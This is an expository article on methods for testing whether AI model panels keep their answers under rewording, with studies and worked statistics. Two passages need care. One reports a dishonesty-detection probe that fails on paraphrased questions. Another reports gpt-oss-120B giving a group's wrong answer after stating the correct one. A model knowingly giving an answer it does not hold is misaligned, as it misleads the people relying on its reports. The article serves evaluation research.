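The original problem describes the gamble fully but states only the gain or only the loss for the sure option. Under the gain wording, the formula gives 0 − 1 = −1, which favors the sure option. Under the loss wording, it gives 0 − (−1) = +1, which favors the gamble. If both options are described fully, the result is 0 under either wording and the framing effect should vanish. Most earlier studies found that it did, but it persisted in DeKay's much larger experiment. Missing information therefore seems to explain only part of the effect.

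Anyone who uses framing to test a panel of models can at least remove this ambiguity by stating what happens to everyone under each option, as in "200 people will be saved and 400 will not". One wording can still refer to saving and the other to dying.

### Which models change their choices

Binz and Schulz reported a framing effect in GPT-3 in 2023, and Echterhoff and colleagues found framing among several biases in language models in 2024, according to Chandramouli and Gernand's *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026). Chandramouli and Gernand tested six later models, which they asked to answer without reasoning first.

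Their four scenarios resembled the disease problem. An outbreak threatened 600 people, a financial risk $600,000, a storm 600 pieces of equipment, and a wildfire 600 hectares. The sure option saved a third of what was at risk, and the gamble saved either everything or nothing. Each scenario had a gain wording and a loss wording. In some runs, a model could first read some of seven information cards on topics including cost, timing and the worst case, with a limit of two, three or four cards. The six models made 11,519 choices. The table shows the share of runs in which each model chose the sure option.

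| Model | Gain wording, no cards | Loss wording, no cards | Gain wording, up to four cards | Loss wording, up to four cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 100% | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 100% | 94% |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 98% | 92% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 99% | 68% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 100% | 34% |

Without cards, the loss wording made every model less likely to choose the sure option, by between 27 percentage points (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and 79 (Llama 4 Maverick). If we count each model's more frequent choice as its answer, all six models chose the sure option under the gain wording, but four chose the gamble under the loss wording. The majority choice had reversed in the same way among Tversky and Kahneman's students.

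With up to four cards, five of the six models still preferred the sure option under the loss wording, so the consensus remained. But a tester who recorded only the majority answer would have missed that Llama 4 Maverick's gap was still 32 points and that GPT-4o-mini's had grown from 60 to 66.

The extra information on the cards may have made the models less sensitive to wording, but it may only have pushed them towards the sure option, since most of the details counted against the gamble. The format also changed, because models with cards first chose what to read and then answered in a second step. Chandramouli and Gernand note that a set of cards balanced between the two options would be needed to tell these explanations apart. A tester who adds background to a question should check whether it favors one of the answers.

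The size of the effect also depended on the exact sentences. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each original scenario that kept the same numbers and the same gain or loss wording. Without cards, the framing gap varied by 7 to 50 points across the three versions, depending on the model. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o had cards, almost all of their remaining sensitivity came from one scenario, the outbreak in which "400 people will die for certain". Testing only that scenario would have made both models look much more sensitive to framing than they were on the other three topics.

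Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, behave differently when the options have different average payoffs. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles. One pair offered an 80% chance of $5,000 or a sure $3,500. In another version, the same amounts were losses. Ge and colleagues compared every set of choices with those of an imaginary risk-neutral agent, which always picks the higher average payoff. This agent would take the 80% chance of winning, worth $4,000 on average, but would accept the sure loss of $3,500 over a gamble that loses $4,000 on average.

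The leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) matched this agent closely, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Conversational models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. The human participants' correlation with the agent was 0.14, and no leading model resembled them closely. Comparisons between versions of the same open model suggest that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two types of model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, behaved like a conversational model, while its mathematical version behaved like a reasoning model.

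Ge and colleagues also report that framing strongly affected conversational models and hardly affected reasoning models. They measured this with a score for *frame consistency*:

consistency = 1 − average of |*p*(gain) − (1 − *p*(loss))|

Here *p*(gain) is how often a model picks an option when the amounts are winnings, and *p*(loss) is how often it picks the matching option when they are losses. A score of 1 means perfect consistency. The formula counts a choice as consistent if it switches when winnings become losses, because the option with the higher average gain also has the higher average loss. The scores below are for five simple ways of choosing between the sure amount and the gamble.

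| Way of choosing | Gambles to win | Gambles on losses | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the better average payoff | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure amount | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Always gambles | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second row is the pattern Tversky and Kahneman found, and it gets a perfect score because the loss version changes the outcomes as well as the words. Winning $3,500 and losing $3,500 are different events, whereas "200 saved" and "400 die" describe the same event, at least if the numbers are exact. The score therefore measures whether a choice switches when gains become losses, and is little evidence of whether it switches when only the wording changes. The scoring may help explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than conversational models, which surprised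 Ge and colleagues. People were less decisive than the models, and choices close to 50–50 score well.

A low score can also come from a habit unrelated to wording, such as always picking the first option listed, which would give a score of 0 for any fixed order. Option order strongly affected conversational models, so a tester has to vary order and wording separately to tell their effects apart.

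The close match with the risk-neutral agent is better evidence that reasoning models use the amounts and odds. If so, a panel of reasoning models will probably still agree when a tester rewords a gamble whose options have different average payoffs. But that would not show that the answer is a fact, because the models would be agreeing on a rule the question doesn't state, which is to choose the higher average payoff. Someone who takes a sure $3,500 over an 80% chance of $5,000 may simply dislike risk. The rule also gives no answer in the disease problem, where the averages are equal.

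Reasoning models were less steady when Ge and colleagues presented the odds in another form. Instead of "70% chance of $100", a model might see a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs. The leading reasoning models changed their choices only moderately, but the smaller open ones often changed theirs a lot. The new format could also change the apparent odds, because a random list of 20 payoffs may not match the stated ones. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the risk-neutral agent, while asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again.

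Most requests for advice do not include payoffs that a model can add up. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 240 scenarios about health, finance, careers and consumer rights. In each, someone was considering an action such as starting a treatment or making an investment. The gain wording gave the chance of success (for example, 60%), and the loss wording gave the chance of not succeeding (40%). The model had to answer "yes", "no" or "uncertain".

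The recommendation changed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases. It switched between "yes" and "no" in only 0.6%, and all the other changes were to or from "uncertain". The most common change was from "uncertain" when the question gave the chance of success to "no" when it gave the chance of failure. The result of a rewording test can thus depend on whether the tester allows "uncertain" as an answer and whether switching to or from it counts as a change.

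Framing also affected reasoning models. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each changed their recommendation in 33% of cases, compared with 63% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the steadiest model. Yet Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the models that matched the risk-neutral agent in Ge and colleagues' experiment. The two results probably differ because most of the advice scenarios omitted how much the person valued success or feared failure, so no calculation could settle the answer.

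Some of these changes could have been random, since a model may give different answers to the same question. Zhang and colleagues checked this by running three of the models repeatedly on conversational versions of 32 scenarios. Answers to the same wording differed 7% of the time, while answers to the gain and loss wordings differed 34% of the time, so random variation explains only a small part of the effect.

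Stating both probabilities, as in "a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure", reduced how often answers changed on these scenarios from 34% to 7%, about the level of random variation. Telling the models to look past the framing only reduced it to 23%. The improvement from stating both probabilities could mean either that the models had been biased or that they had been making a reasonable guess about the user, because a user who gives both numbers no longer hints at hope or worry. If a panel's consensus reverses between two wordings, the tester can put both descriptions in one prompt and see which answer the models give.

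### Showing the effect or reciting it

Textbooks and articles have described the disease problem and its results for decades, so both are probably in models' training data. A model that chooses the sure option for gains and the gamble for losses may be sensitive to wording, or it may be reproducing the result it learned from descriptions of the experiment. Its reversal would be informative about other questions only if it is sensitive to wording.

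Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tried to separate these explanations in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. The prompts varied in whether they told the model which psychological experiment it was taking part in or presented the choice as a routine task, and in whether they used the textbook disease story or an invented one about a logistics failure. Bose measured the framing effect as the share choosing the sure option under the gain wording minus the share choosing it under the loss wording. Tversky and Kahneman's students would score 0.72 − 0.22 = 0.50.

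| | Experiment not named | Experiment named |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook disease story | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| Invented story | 0.02 | 0.79 |

When the prompt did not name the experiment, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. Naming the experiment produced a larger effect than the one found in people. The effect was larger on the invented story, which the model had probably never seen, so the model was not just repeating the published percentages. It may have learned more generally that framing experiments are supposed to find a difference between gains and losses, and answered to match. Bose tested framing on only this model, with one story of each kind, so the results may not hold for other models or stories.

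Another of Bose's experiments makes the idea of acting a part more plausible. In the Asch conformity experiment, a participant hears several people give the same wrong answer to an easy question about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. In some responses it stated the correct answer and then gave the group's. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed under either prompt, so naming an experiment does not affect every model. Bose did not try a wrong label, which could show whether the model was following the name or recognizing the experiment.

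Familiarity seems to matter less to people. *Online panels in social science research* reports that about a quarter of participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk had seen the disease problem before, and that earlier exposure made no difference to the size of the framing effect. Among all the Mechanical Turk participants, 73.7% chose the sure option when outcomes were described as gains and 41.0% when they were described as losses.

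Recitation also can't easily explain every result from models. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenario texts never named the experiment, yet all six of their models showed large effects without cards, including on invented stories about equipment and wildfires. Those models answered directly, whereas gpt-oss-120B is a reasoning model. This difference fits the split Ge and colleagues found, although nobody has yet run the same labelled and unlabelled prompts on both kinds of model.

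A tester can reduce the risk of recitation by using new stories and not mentioning psychology, bias or framing. Other parts of the prompt can also affect the result. When Bose added a sentence describing gpt-oss-120B as sceptical and comfortable disagreeing with others, the effect in the named condition reversed, to −0.32 on the disease story and −0.46 on the invented one. If panel members have different standing instructions, those instructions could change how each responds to a rewording.

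The unlabelled result also shows that an answer can survive rewording without reflecting a fact. gpt-oss-120B chose the sure option under both wordings, although the gamble saves just as many people on average. Its stability reflected a consistent preference for certainty, and the opposite choice would have been equally acceptable.

Stability is worse when it occurs because a model fails to respond to a change that ought to matter. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed the meaning of 30 short moral scenarios by altering a few words in each. They asked 374 people and four models to rate the original or altered actions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The models' ratings had correlations of at least 0.97 with the human ones on the original scenarios, but diverged from them on the altered versions.

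| Original and altered action | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.9 / 0.5 | −3.9 / −3.8 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.6 / −1.4 | 3.9 / 3.8 |
| Closing the elevator door before an elderly neighbor / an elderly mosquito gets in | −2.4 / 1.2 | −3.5 / −3.3 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the average human rating moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1 70B's by 1.18. The average rating from Centaur, a version of Llama trained on millions of responses from psychology experiments, moved by 1.25. Schröder and colleagues conclude that these models respond more to whether two sentences look similar than to whether they mean similar things.

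GPT-4o-mini kept its high rating for the prisoners campaign when a change of wording reversed the campaign's purpose. An ordinary rewording test would have counted this as consistency. All four models predate the reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study, and newer models may well notice such changes. A tester can check by adding a few questions in which changing one word should change the answer, such as replacing "wrongfully" with "rightfully". If the panel still gives its old answer to those questions, its agreement across harmless paraphrases is not evidence that it understood the original question.

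## How to test whether a consensus survives rewording

A rewording test is unreliable if the wordings ask different questions, or if the answers differ only because a model does not always answer the same prompt the same way.

### Six kinds of rewording

The table runs from changes in a question's layout to changes in its content.

| Change | Example | How to check that the question stays the same |
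|---|---|---|
| Option order | "Canberra or Sydney?" / "Sydney or Canberra?" | Compare the options word for word, and avoid options such as "none of the above" that depend on their place |
| Labels | "Case 1" and "Case 2" / "(A)" and "(B)" | Confirm that each label still points to the intended text |
| Polarity | "Do you approve?" / "Do you oppose?" | List the views a person could hold and work out how each would answer both questions |
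| Paraphrase | "What is Australia's capital?" / "Which city is the capital of Australia?" | Have independent judges compare the two texts |
| Translation | English / Spanish | Have a second translator put the question back into English, and a bilingual speaker check the key terms |
| Definition for a disputed term | "Is Pluto a planet?" / "Is Pluto a round body that orbits the Sun and has cleared its orbit?" | Ask whether everyone who uses the term accepts the definition |

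Even a shallow rewording can have a large effect. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested a probe, a simple classifier for detecting signs of dishonesty in a model's internal activity, on three levels of paraphrase: replacing words, restructuring sentences, and translating a question into another language and back. The probe scored almost 1 on the original style of question and between 0.52 and 0.59 on the paraphrases, where 0.5 is chance. Replacing words lowered the score about as much as translating there and back.

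Paraphrases need the most checking, because a small slip can add or drop a condition. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), one model writes the paraphrases and two others, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, judge them. The judges check whether the original and the paraphrase "ask the same thing, carry the same assumptions, and admit the same answer". A separate program then estimates whether each text implies the other, and both estimates must exceed 0.75. Both directions are needed because a text can imply another that leaves out a detail, as "Anna owns a red car" implies "Anna owns a car".

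Language models used as judges may share a blind spot, just as the panel may. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) therefore added a human check. At least three graduate students compared each of 500 pairs of questions, and the majority decided. They could accept a pair only if the paraphrase did not change the entities, relations, conditions or intent of the original.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) also required a substantive change in wording, which excludes paraphrases too similar to the original to test anything. Two judges both had to accept each rewrite on all four criteria. The researchers did not repair rejected rewrites or look at the tested models' answers when selecting. Any tester should select paraphrases without looking at the answers, because discarding those that change the consensus makes it appear to survive rewording.

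A tester needs several paraphrases, because no style of paraphrase seems to be a safe default. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined 50 prompts that tell a model how to grade answers and classified them by six features, such as whether they began "Act as a judge" or "You are an expert evaluator". None of the features was consistently associated with higher agreement between models.

Translating a question back into English catches translation mistakes but misses differences between languages in how a term is usually defined, such as which landmasses count as separate continents. Unlike the other changes, replacing a term with a definition tests whether the answer changes with the definition, so it is best to try two competing definitions.

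### When are opposite questions equivalent?

Reversing a question's polarity looks like the strictest test, since logic should settle whether "yes" to one question matches "no" to its opposite. For *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, Elkins and Chun (2026) wrote 14 ethical scenarios, each with an action and a goal it would serve, and put them to 23 models in four wordings. Each model answered "agree" or "disagree" to each wording about 30 times, which gave 39,975 usable decisions. Elkins and Chun then converted each answer into a decision for or against the action, so disagreeing with "they should not do it" counted as endorsing the action, just like agreeing with "they should do it".

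Their index for each model and scenario is

index = highest endorsement rate − lowest endorsement rate

across the four wordings. It is 0 if the model endorses the action equally often under all four, and 1 if it always endorses it under one wording and never under another. The average was 0.52. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0 and the small open model OLMo 3 7B scored 1. The table gives the average results for the eight small open models. The last column follows from the one before it.

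| Wording | Answer that counts as endorsing | Endorsed the action | Answered "disagree" |
|---|---|---|---|
| They should do it | Agree | 29% | 71% |
| They should not do it | Disagree | 80% | 80% |
| They should pursue the goal even if it means doing it | Agree | 46% | 54% |
| They should not pursue the goal if it means doing it | Disagree | 97% | 97% |

Elkins and Chun suggest that these models overlook the word "not". Based on the last column, a simpler possibility is that the models tend to disagree with whatever anyone proposes. A model that always answered "disagree" would get the maximum index of 1 even if it understood every word.

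The scoring also mishandles the view that an action is allowed but not required. Someone who holds this view should disagree with both "they should do it" and "they should not do it". The scoring treats the first disagreement as rejecting the action and the second as endorsing it, so this coherent view also gets an index of 1. Elkins and Chun acknowledge a different problem, which is that "should not" leaks information by suggesting that somebody was considering the action.

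To check whether two questions are opposites, a tester can list the possible views (here, that the action is required, optional or forbidden) and see whether each view leads to opposite answers. "Should they?" and "should they not?" fail this test because someone who thinks the action is optional would answer no to both. "Is it permissible?" and "is it forbidden?" pass for all three views. "Approve" and "oppose" fail too, because a person can do neither.

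### Separating the stance from the format

When a model answers two equivalent questions differently, the change alone does not show which feature of the wording caused it. In a typical yes-or-no question, "yes" is a particular word, it comes first, and it affirms whatever the question proposes, and any of these could influence the answer. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate them.

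Huang used 20 moral dilemmas on subjects such as assisted dying and redistribution. In each, one course of action causes harm or breaks a rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. The basic unit of the experiment is a *flip pair*, two wordings of the same decision that differ in one feature of the answer format. For example, a model might receive "Do you approve of this course? Answer only with yes or no" and, in a separate conversation, the same text with "oppose" in place of "approve". It endorses the course by answering "yes" to the first question or "no" to the second.

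Let *p*₊ be how often the model endorses the course when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and *p*₋ how often it does so when "no" is. Huang combines them in two ways:

*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

The first number, *z*, estimates the model's stance, from −1 (always against the course) to +1 (always for it). The second, *b*, measures how much the question's format shifts the answers. If *p*₊ is 0.90 and *p*₋ is 0.20, then *z* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.70. This model answers "yes" to "do you approve?" 90% of the time and "yes" to "do you oppose?" 80% of the time. It has almost no stance but a strong tendency to answer "yes", so a tester who asked only the first question would wrongly conclude that it strongly favoured the course.

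The leaning could still be towards the first option, since both questions ended "yes or no". The next step is to repeat the pair with "no or yes" and compare the two values of *b*:

position pull = (*b* with "yes" first − *b* with "no" first) / 2

word pull = (*b* with "yes" first + *b* with "no" first) / 2

If *b* is 0.70 with "yes" first and 0.30 with "no" first, the position pull is 0.20 and the word pull is 0.50, which add up to the original 0.70.

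What remains is partly a pull towards the word "yes" and partly a pull towards affirming, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*. To tell these apart, Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with the letters A and B, then varied three things independently: whether the question said "approve" or "oppose", which letter meant yes, and which came first. That makes eight wordings. Four of them are enough to show how different habits leave different patterns:

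| Question and answer key | Always picks A | Always picks the first option | Always affirms | Favours the course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve? "A for yes or B for no" | A | A | A | A |
| Approve? "B for yes or A for no" | A | B | B | B |
| Oppose? "A for yes or B for no" | A | A | A | B |
| Oppose? "B for no or A for yes" | A | B | A | B |

Averaging over all eight wordings in the right combinations gives a separate score for each habit, because the other three cancel out.

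### What the crossed design found

Huang ran the experiment on ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differed in how much reasoning the model could do. The experiment took 1,353,104 requests, but they provide far fewer independent pieces of evidence because most of the analysis uses the same 18 dilemmas. Huang calculated the margins of error from the variation between dilemmas.

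Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest ordinary flip effect, with a *b* of −0.91 when "yes" came first. About 95% of the answers Huang could score were "no", whether the question used "approve" or "oppose". The word pull was −0.70, the position pull was −0.21, and the verdict pull was close to zero. The model's bias was therefore against the word "yes", not against affirming in general.

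GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had the reverse pattern. Its ordinary flip effect was −0.08, within the margin of error, so a tester who ran only that test would have put it among the least biased models. With letters for answers, its verdict pull was +0.42, meaning it affirmed what the question proposed 71% of the time, compared with 50% for a model without this pull. The pull persisted when Huang replaced the letters with numerals or with plus and minus signs.

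A yes-or-no flip can miss such a habit because answering "yes" always means affirming the claim, so a tendency to affirm would cancel out a tendency to avoid the word "yes". Alternatively, the habit may be stronger when the model answers with a letter, such as A or B.

The verdict pull also depended on how Huang reversed the question. In another experiment, Huang replaced the whole question instead of one verb, so that one version asked about taking the course and the other about taking the alternative. Luna's verdict pull fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer clearly different from zero, and a new pull away from "yes" appeared. The +0.42 therefore describes Luna with the original pair of verbs. A tester who reverses a question in only one way may mistake the effect of that reversal for a general bias.

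A small format pull can also mean that the model had already made up its mind. Huang describes this with a logistic curve σ, which turns any number into a probability:

*p*₊ = σ((*θ* + *m*) / *s*) and *p*₋ = σ((*θ* − *m*) / *s*)

Here *θ* is the model's stance as measured on numerical rating scales, *m* is how far the format can push it, and *s* is how gradually the model's answers change as its stance does. Suppose *m* and *s* are both 0.2. On a dilemma where the model is undecided (*θ* = 0), *p*₊ is 0.73 and *p*₋ is 0.27, so *b* is 0.46. On one where it strongly favours the course (*θ* = 0.8), the rates are 0.99 and 0.95, so *b* is only 0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but the format can tip the answer only when the stance is weak. A panel whose answers stay the same across formats on easy questions could still change them on harder ones.

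Letting models answer in their own words avoids much of the problem. Huang also asked models what they would do, without offering yes/no or lettered options, and had two other models classify each reply. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they never recorded opposite decisions for the same reply. A tester can use free answers to check the fixed formats, though someone then has to classify the replies.

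### Conclusions that changed with the labels

A question's format can sway a model's answers and mislead researchers who think they are measuring its values. In *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Takemoto asked models whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail, and inferred preferences such as saving humans over pets. In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), Oh and Demberg first reproduced Takemoto's results for the small model Llama 2 7B. They then changed only the labels, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". With the new labels, the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and almost every preference reversed.

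The preferences came from how the original program arranged the options. Among the scenarios that set pets against humans, Case 1 spared the pets about three times as often as the humans. A model that always picked Case 1 would therefore seem to prefer pets. Oh and Demberg generated new scenarios in which each feature appeared equally often in Case 1 and Case 2, a standard precaution in experiments on people.

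Balancing the options removed the false preferences but did not make the answers stable. Oh and Demberg tried 16 prompts that varied the order, labels, punctuation and instructions. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model in this test, gave the same answer under all 16 prompts on 12.61% of the dilemmas. They also wrote control questions in which one option killed people and the other spared them with no downside. The model answered 64.52% of these correctly under every prompt. The contrast suggests that it could follow the instructions but often had no settled preference between the lives in the dilemmas. All the models were older, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

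The control result also shows that requiring the same answer from every wording is a demanding test. The model averaged 99% correct with "Case" labels and 94% with letters, yet more than a third of its answers failed under at least one wording. Many of the errors came from one awkward format that listed option (B) before option (A).

### From one model to a panel

With a panel, the tester wants to know whether the majority answer changes, and the answer may change by chance. Suppose nine models each choose A with probability 0.7, independently and under both wordings. The wording has no effect at all. If the tester asks each model once, the chance that at least five choose A is 0.901. The chance that the two wordings produce different majorities is then

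2 × 0.901 × 0.099 ≈ 0.18

Nearly one question in five would seem to show a reversal. Asking each model several times and counting its most frequent answer as its vote reduces the problem:

| Each model's chance of choosing A | One sample per model | Five samples | Fifteen samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 39% | 21% | 5% |
| 0.7 | 18% | 1.6% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

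Repetition doesn't help in the first row because there is no consensus to find. For that reason it is better to set a minimum share, such as two thirds of the models, before calling an answer a consensus. A full procedure might look like this:

1. Choose the wordings, the allowed answers, the minimum share and the number of samples before seeing any results.
2. Put each wording to each model repeatedly, in a new conversation each time, and convert the answers to a common form. "No" to "do you oppose?" becomes an endorsement, for example.
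3. For each wording, record the consensus, the share of models behind it, and how often each model gave that answer.
4. Run the original wording again in full, and also run a harmless paraphrase, to see how much the results move anyway.
5. Record a reversal if two wordings produce different consensuses and the change is larger than repeated sampling explains. If the share merely falls below the minimum, record a lost consensus instead.
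6. Correct for the number of questions.

Shuffling the answers is a simple way to make the comparison in step 5. The tester pools each model's answers to the two wordings, deals them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates how much the panel's average changes. Repeating this several thousand times shows how much the average would change by chance if the wording made no difference. If 1% of the shuffles produce a change at least as large as the real one, the *p*-value is 0.01. The result applies only to the models on the panel, and a different panel might react differently.

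The paraphrase in step 4 also tests whether any small edit would change the answers. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions and found that the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question, 14.1% of the answers changed. The difference was not statistically significant, so the test did not show that gender caused the changes. A tester who reverses the options and sees the answers reverse should likewise check whether a paraphrase has the same effect before blaming the order.

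A fair comparison requires edits of similar size, so Yang and colleagues matched the share of tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads) that each edit changed. They also recommend comparing probabilities as well as final answers, because the probability a model gives an answer can drop from 95% to 85% while that answer remains its most likely one. Their method still detected a clear gender bias in a test where models inferred people's occupations from short biographies, so it does not explain away every effect.

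Scores that subtract the lowest rate from the highest need a noise floor too, because random variation can only push them up. With 30 samples per wording, a model that chose at random under all four of Elkins and Chun's wordings would get an index of about 0.19 on average, just under the 0.2 cutoff below which they call a model robust on a scenario.

Once there are enough samples to pass these checks, adding wordings is usually more useful than adding repetitions, because repeating one wording gives a more precise answer to that wording but little information about the others. When Huang had models rate the dilemmas on numerical scales, variation between repeats made up only 9.8% of the spread across equivalent wordings in the median configuration, and the rest came from the wordings themselves.

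Testing more questions produces more false alarms. With 200 questions, none of them affected by wording, a threshold of *p* < 0.05 would flag about ten. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which Elkins and Chun used, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged results. It ranks the *p*-values from smallest to largest, compares the *k*-th of *n* with 0.05 × *k*/*n*, and flags every result up to the last one that falls within its limit. For five questions with *p*-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.30, the limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The procedure flags the first three but not the fourth, which would have been flagged if tested alone, because 0.045 is above its limit of 0.04.

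In Elkins and Chun's audit, 61.9% of model-scenario combinations still showed an effect after this correction. Huang applied a stricter correction, which limits the chance of even one false alarm, and ignored effects of 0.05 or less. Even so, 20 of the 23 configurations had at least one format pull.

### Calibrating the test

None of these statistics measures how often a consensus on a factual question reverses, or how often a consensus survives on a question with no right answer. To find out, the tester has to run the procedure on questions already sorted into those two kinds. Oh and Demberg's experiment is a small example. If survival meant the same answer under all 16 prompts, 87% of the dilemmas would fail, as intended, but so would 35% of the controls. Accepting 14 matching answers out of 16 would pass more of the controls, but also more of the dilemmas. A tester can use half of the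 sorted questions to choose the cut-off and the other half to measure the error rates.

One source of questions without a single right answer is the No-Consensus Benchmark, from *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025). Its questions, about 900 in total, come from ten datasets and cover seven categories, including moral dilemmas, social norms, matters of taste and unsolved scientific problems. Each question has two possible answers, such as yes and no. Where the original dataset recorded people's answers, Radharapu and colleagues generally kept a question only if no more than 70% of people had chosen the same answer.

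However, people also disagree about some questions of fact. The benchmark includes "Are there parallel universes?" and "Were Adam and Eve real historical figures?", for example. Radharapu and colleagues concede that people may dispute whether a given question belongs in the set. A tester who wants to separate factual questions from convention-bound ones should first remove questions like these two. "Is it more enjoyable to listen to live music than recorded music?" is a safer choice, but it is a matter of taste. The benchmark has few questions about pure conventions or arbitrary picks, so the tester would have to add some.

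The sorted questions should also resemble the ones people will use the test on. The panel will already agree on those, so questions that split it from the start don't help calibrate the test. The factual questions should include hard ones, because answers that models give with high confidence will survive almost any change of format, and a test calibrated on easy facts would make factual agreement look more robust than it is.

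Models' answers also depend on the task. Radharapu and colleagues found that models often called a question debatable when asked directly and given that option, but were much more likely to pick a side when judging two written arguments, even though they could declare a tie. Error rates from direct questions may therefore be wrong for a panel of judges, which needs its own calibration on pairs of responses.

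## Choices with several acceptable answers, where the consensus moves

When a question has several acceptable answers, rewording it may be enough to move a whole panel of models from one answer to another. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, found such a reversal across 82 models from 11 families, using a question about a vote in which some of the voters could die.

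### A vote on who survives

Each model had to imagine being a living person in a world where everyone must choose option A or option B. Wang and Zhang explained the consequences in two ways:

- Individual wording: you live if you choose A. If you choose B, you die unless at least half of all people choose B too.
- Group wording: if A gets more than half of the votes, the people who chose B die. If B gets more than half, nobody dies.

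To show that the wordings are equivalent, Wang and Zhang compared them in four cases:

| Your choice | Share who choose B | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Half or more | You live | Everyone lives |
| A | Less than half | You live | Only those who chose A live |
| B | Half or more | You live | Everyone lives |
| B | Less than half | You die | Only those who chose A live |

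In every row, what happens to you is the same under both wordings. Each model answered each wording 20 times, in separate conversations. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers under the individual wording and 68.8% under the group wording.

| Family (number of models) | Chose B, individual wording | Chose B, group wording |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral (3) | 0% | 100% |
| Llama (7) | 0% | 85% |
| Doubao (4) | 0% | 84% |
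| Kimi (3) | 0% | 80% |
| Claude (14) | 0% | 71% |
| GPT (18) | 9% | 71% |
| Qwen (15) | 5% | 71% |
| Grok (3) | 3% | 68% |
| GLM (8) | 4% | 46% |
| Gemini (4) | 0% | 38% |
| DeepSeek (3) | 25% | 35% |

The leading answer changed from A to B in nine of the eleven families. In GLM, B led with less than half of the answers, because a fifth chose neither option. Gemini and DeepSeek still favoured A under the group wording, and DeepSeek's small shift could be chance. The Claude models never chose B under the individual wording and never chose A under the group wording. Their other answers were refusals or replies without a clear choice.

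Wang and Zhang set the models to answer with little randomness, so a model's 20 answers to each wording are probably close to copies of one another. The 1,640 answers to each wording are therefore weaker evidence than 1,640 independent answers would be. The agreement between families is more convincing. All eleven moved the same way, which would happen only about once in a thousand experiments if each family were equally likely to move in either direction.

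### Is either answer wrong?

Everyone lives if everyone chooses A or if at least half choose B. A voter who switches to B when everyone else is choosing A dies without saving anyone, while switching to A when B has a comfortable majority changes nothing. A voter who wants everyone to live therefore has to guess which outcome the others are aiming for, much as a driver needs to know which side of the road others use, a convention in Lewis's sense.

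Unlike the two sides of the road, A and B are not equally good for everyone. A selfish voter should choose A, which guarantees survival. The same vote is known online as the Button Dilemma, with a red button for A and a blue one for B. In an essay, the Prindle Institute, an ethics centre, uses a grid of outcomes to show red's advantage, but declines to call either button more defensible because a voter may also care about the people who press blue.

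Caring about others does not settle the matter in favour of B. Take a group of ten in which B needs five votes, and a voter who counts every life equally, including their own:

- If exactly four of the others choose B, the voter can save all four by choosing B too.
- If three or fewer choose B, joining them costs the voter's life and saves nobody.
- If five or more choose B, everyone lives whatever the voter does.

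Suppose the voter has no idea what the others will do and treats every number of B votes from 0 to 9 as equally likely. Choosing B then saves 4 × 1/10 = 0.4 lives on average and loses 1 × 4/10 = 0.4. The expected gain and loss are equal for a group of any size. A voter should choose B if they expect a close result and A if they expect few B votes.

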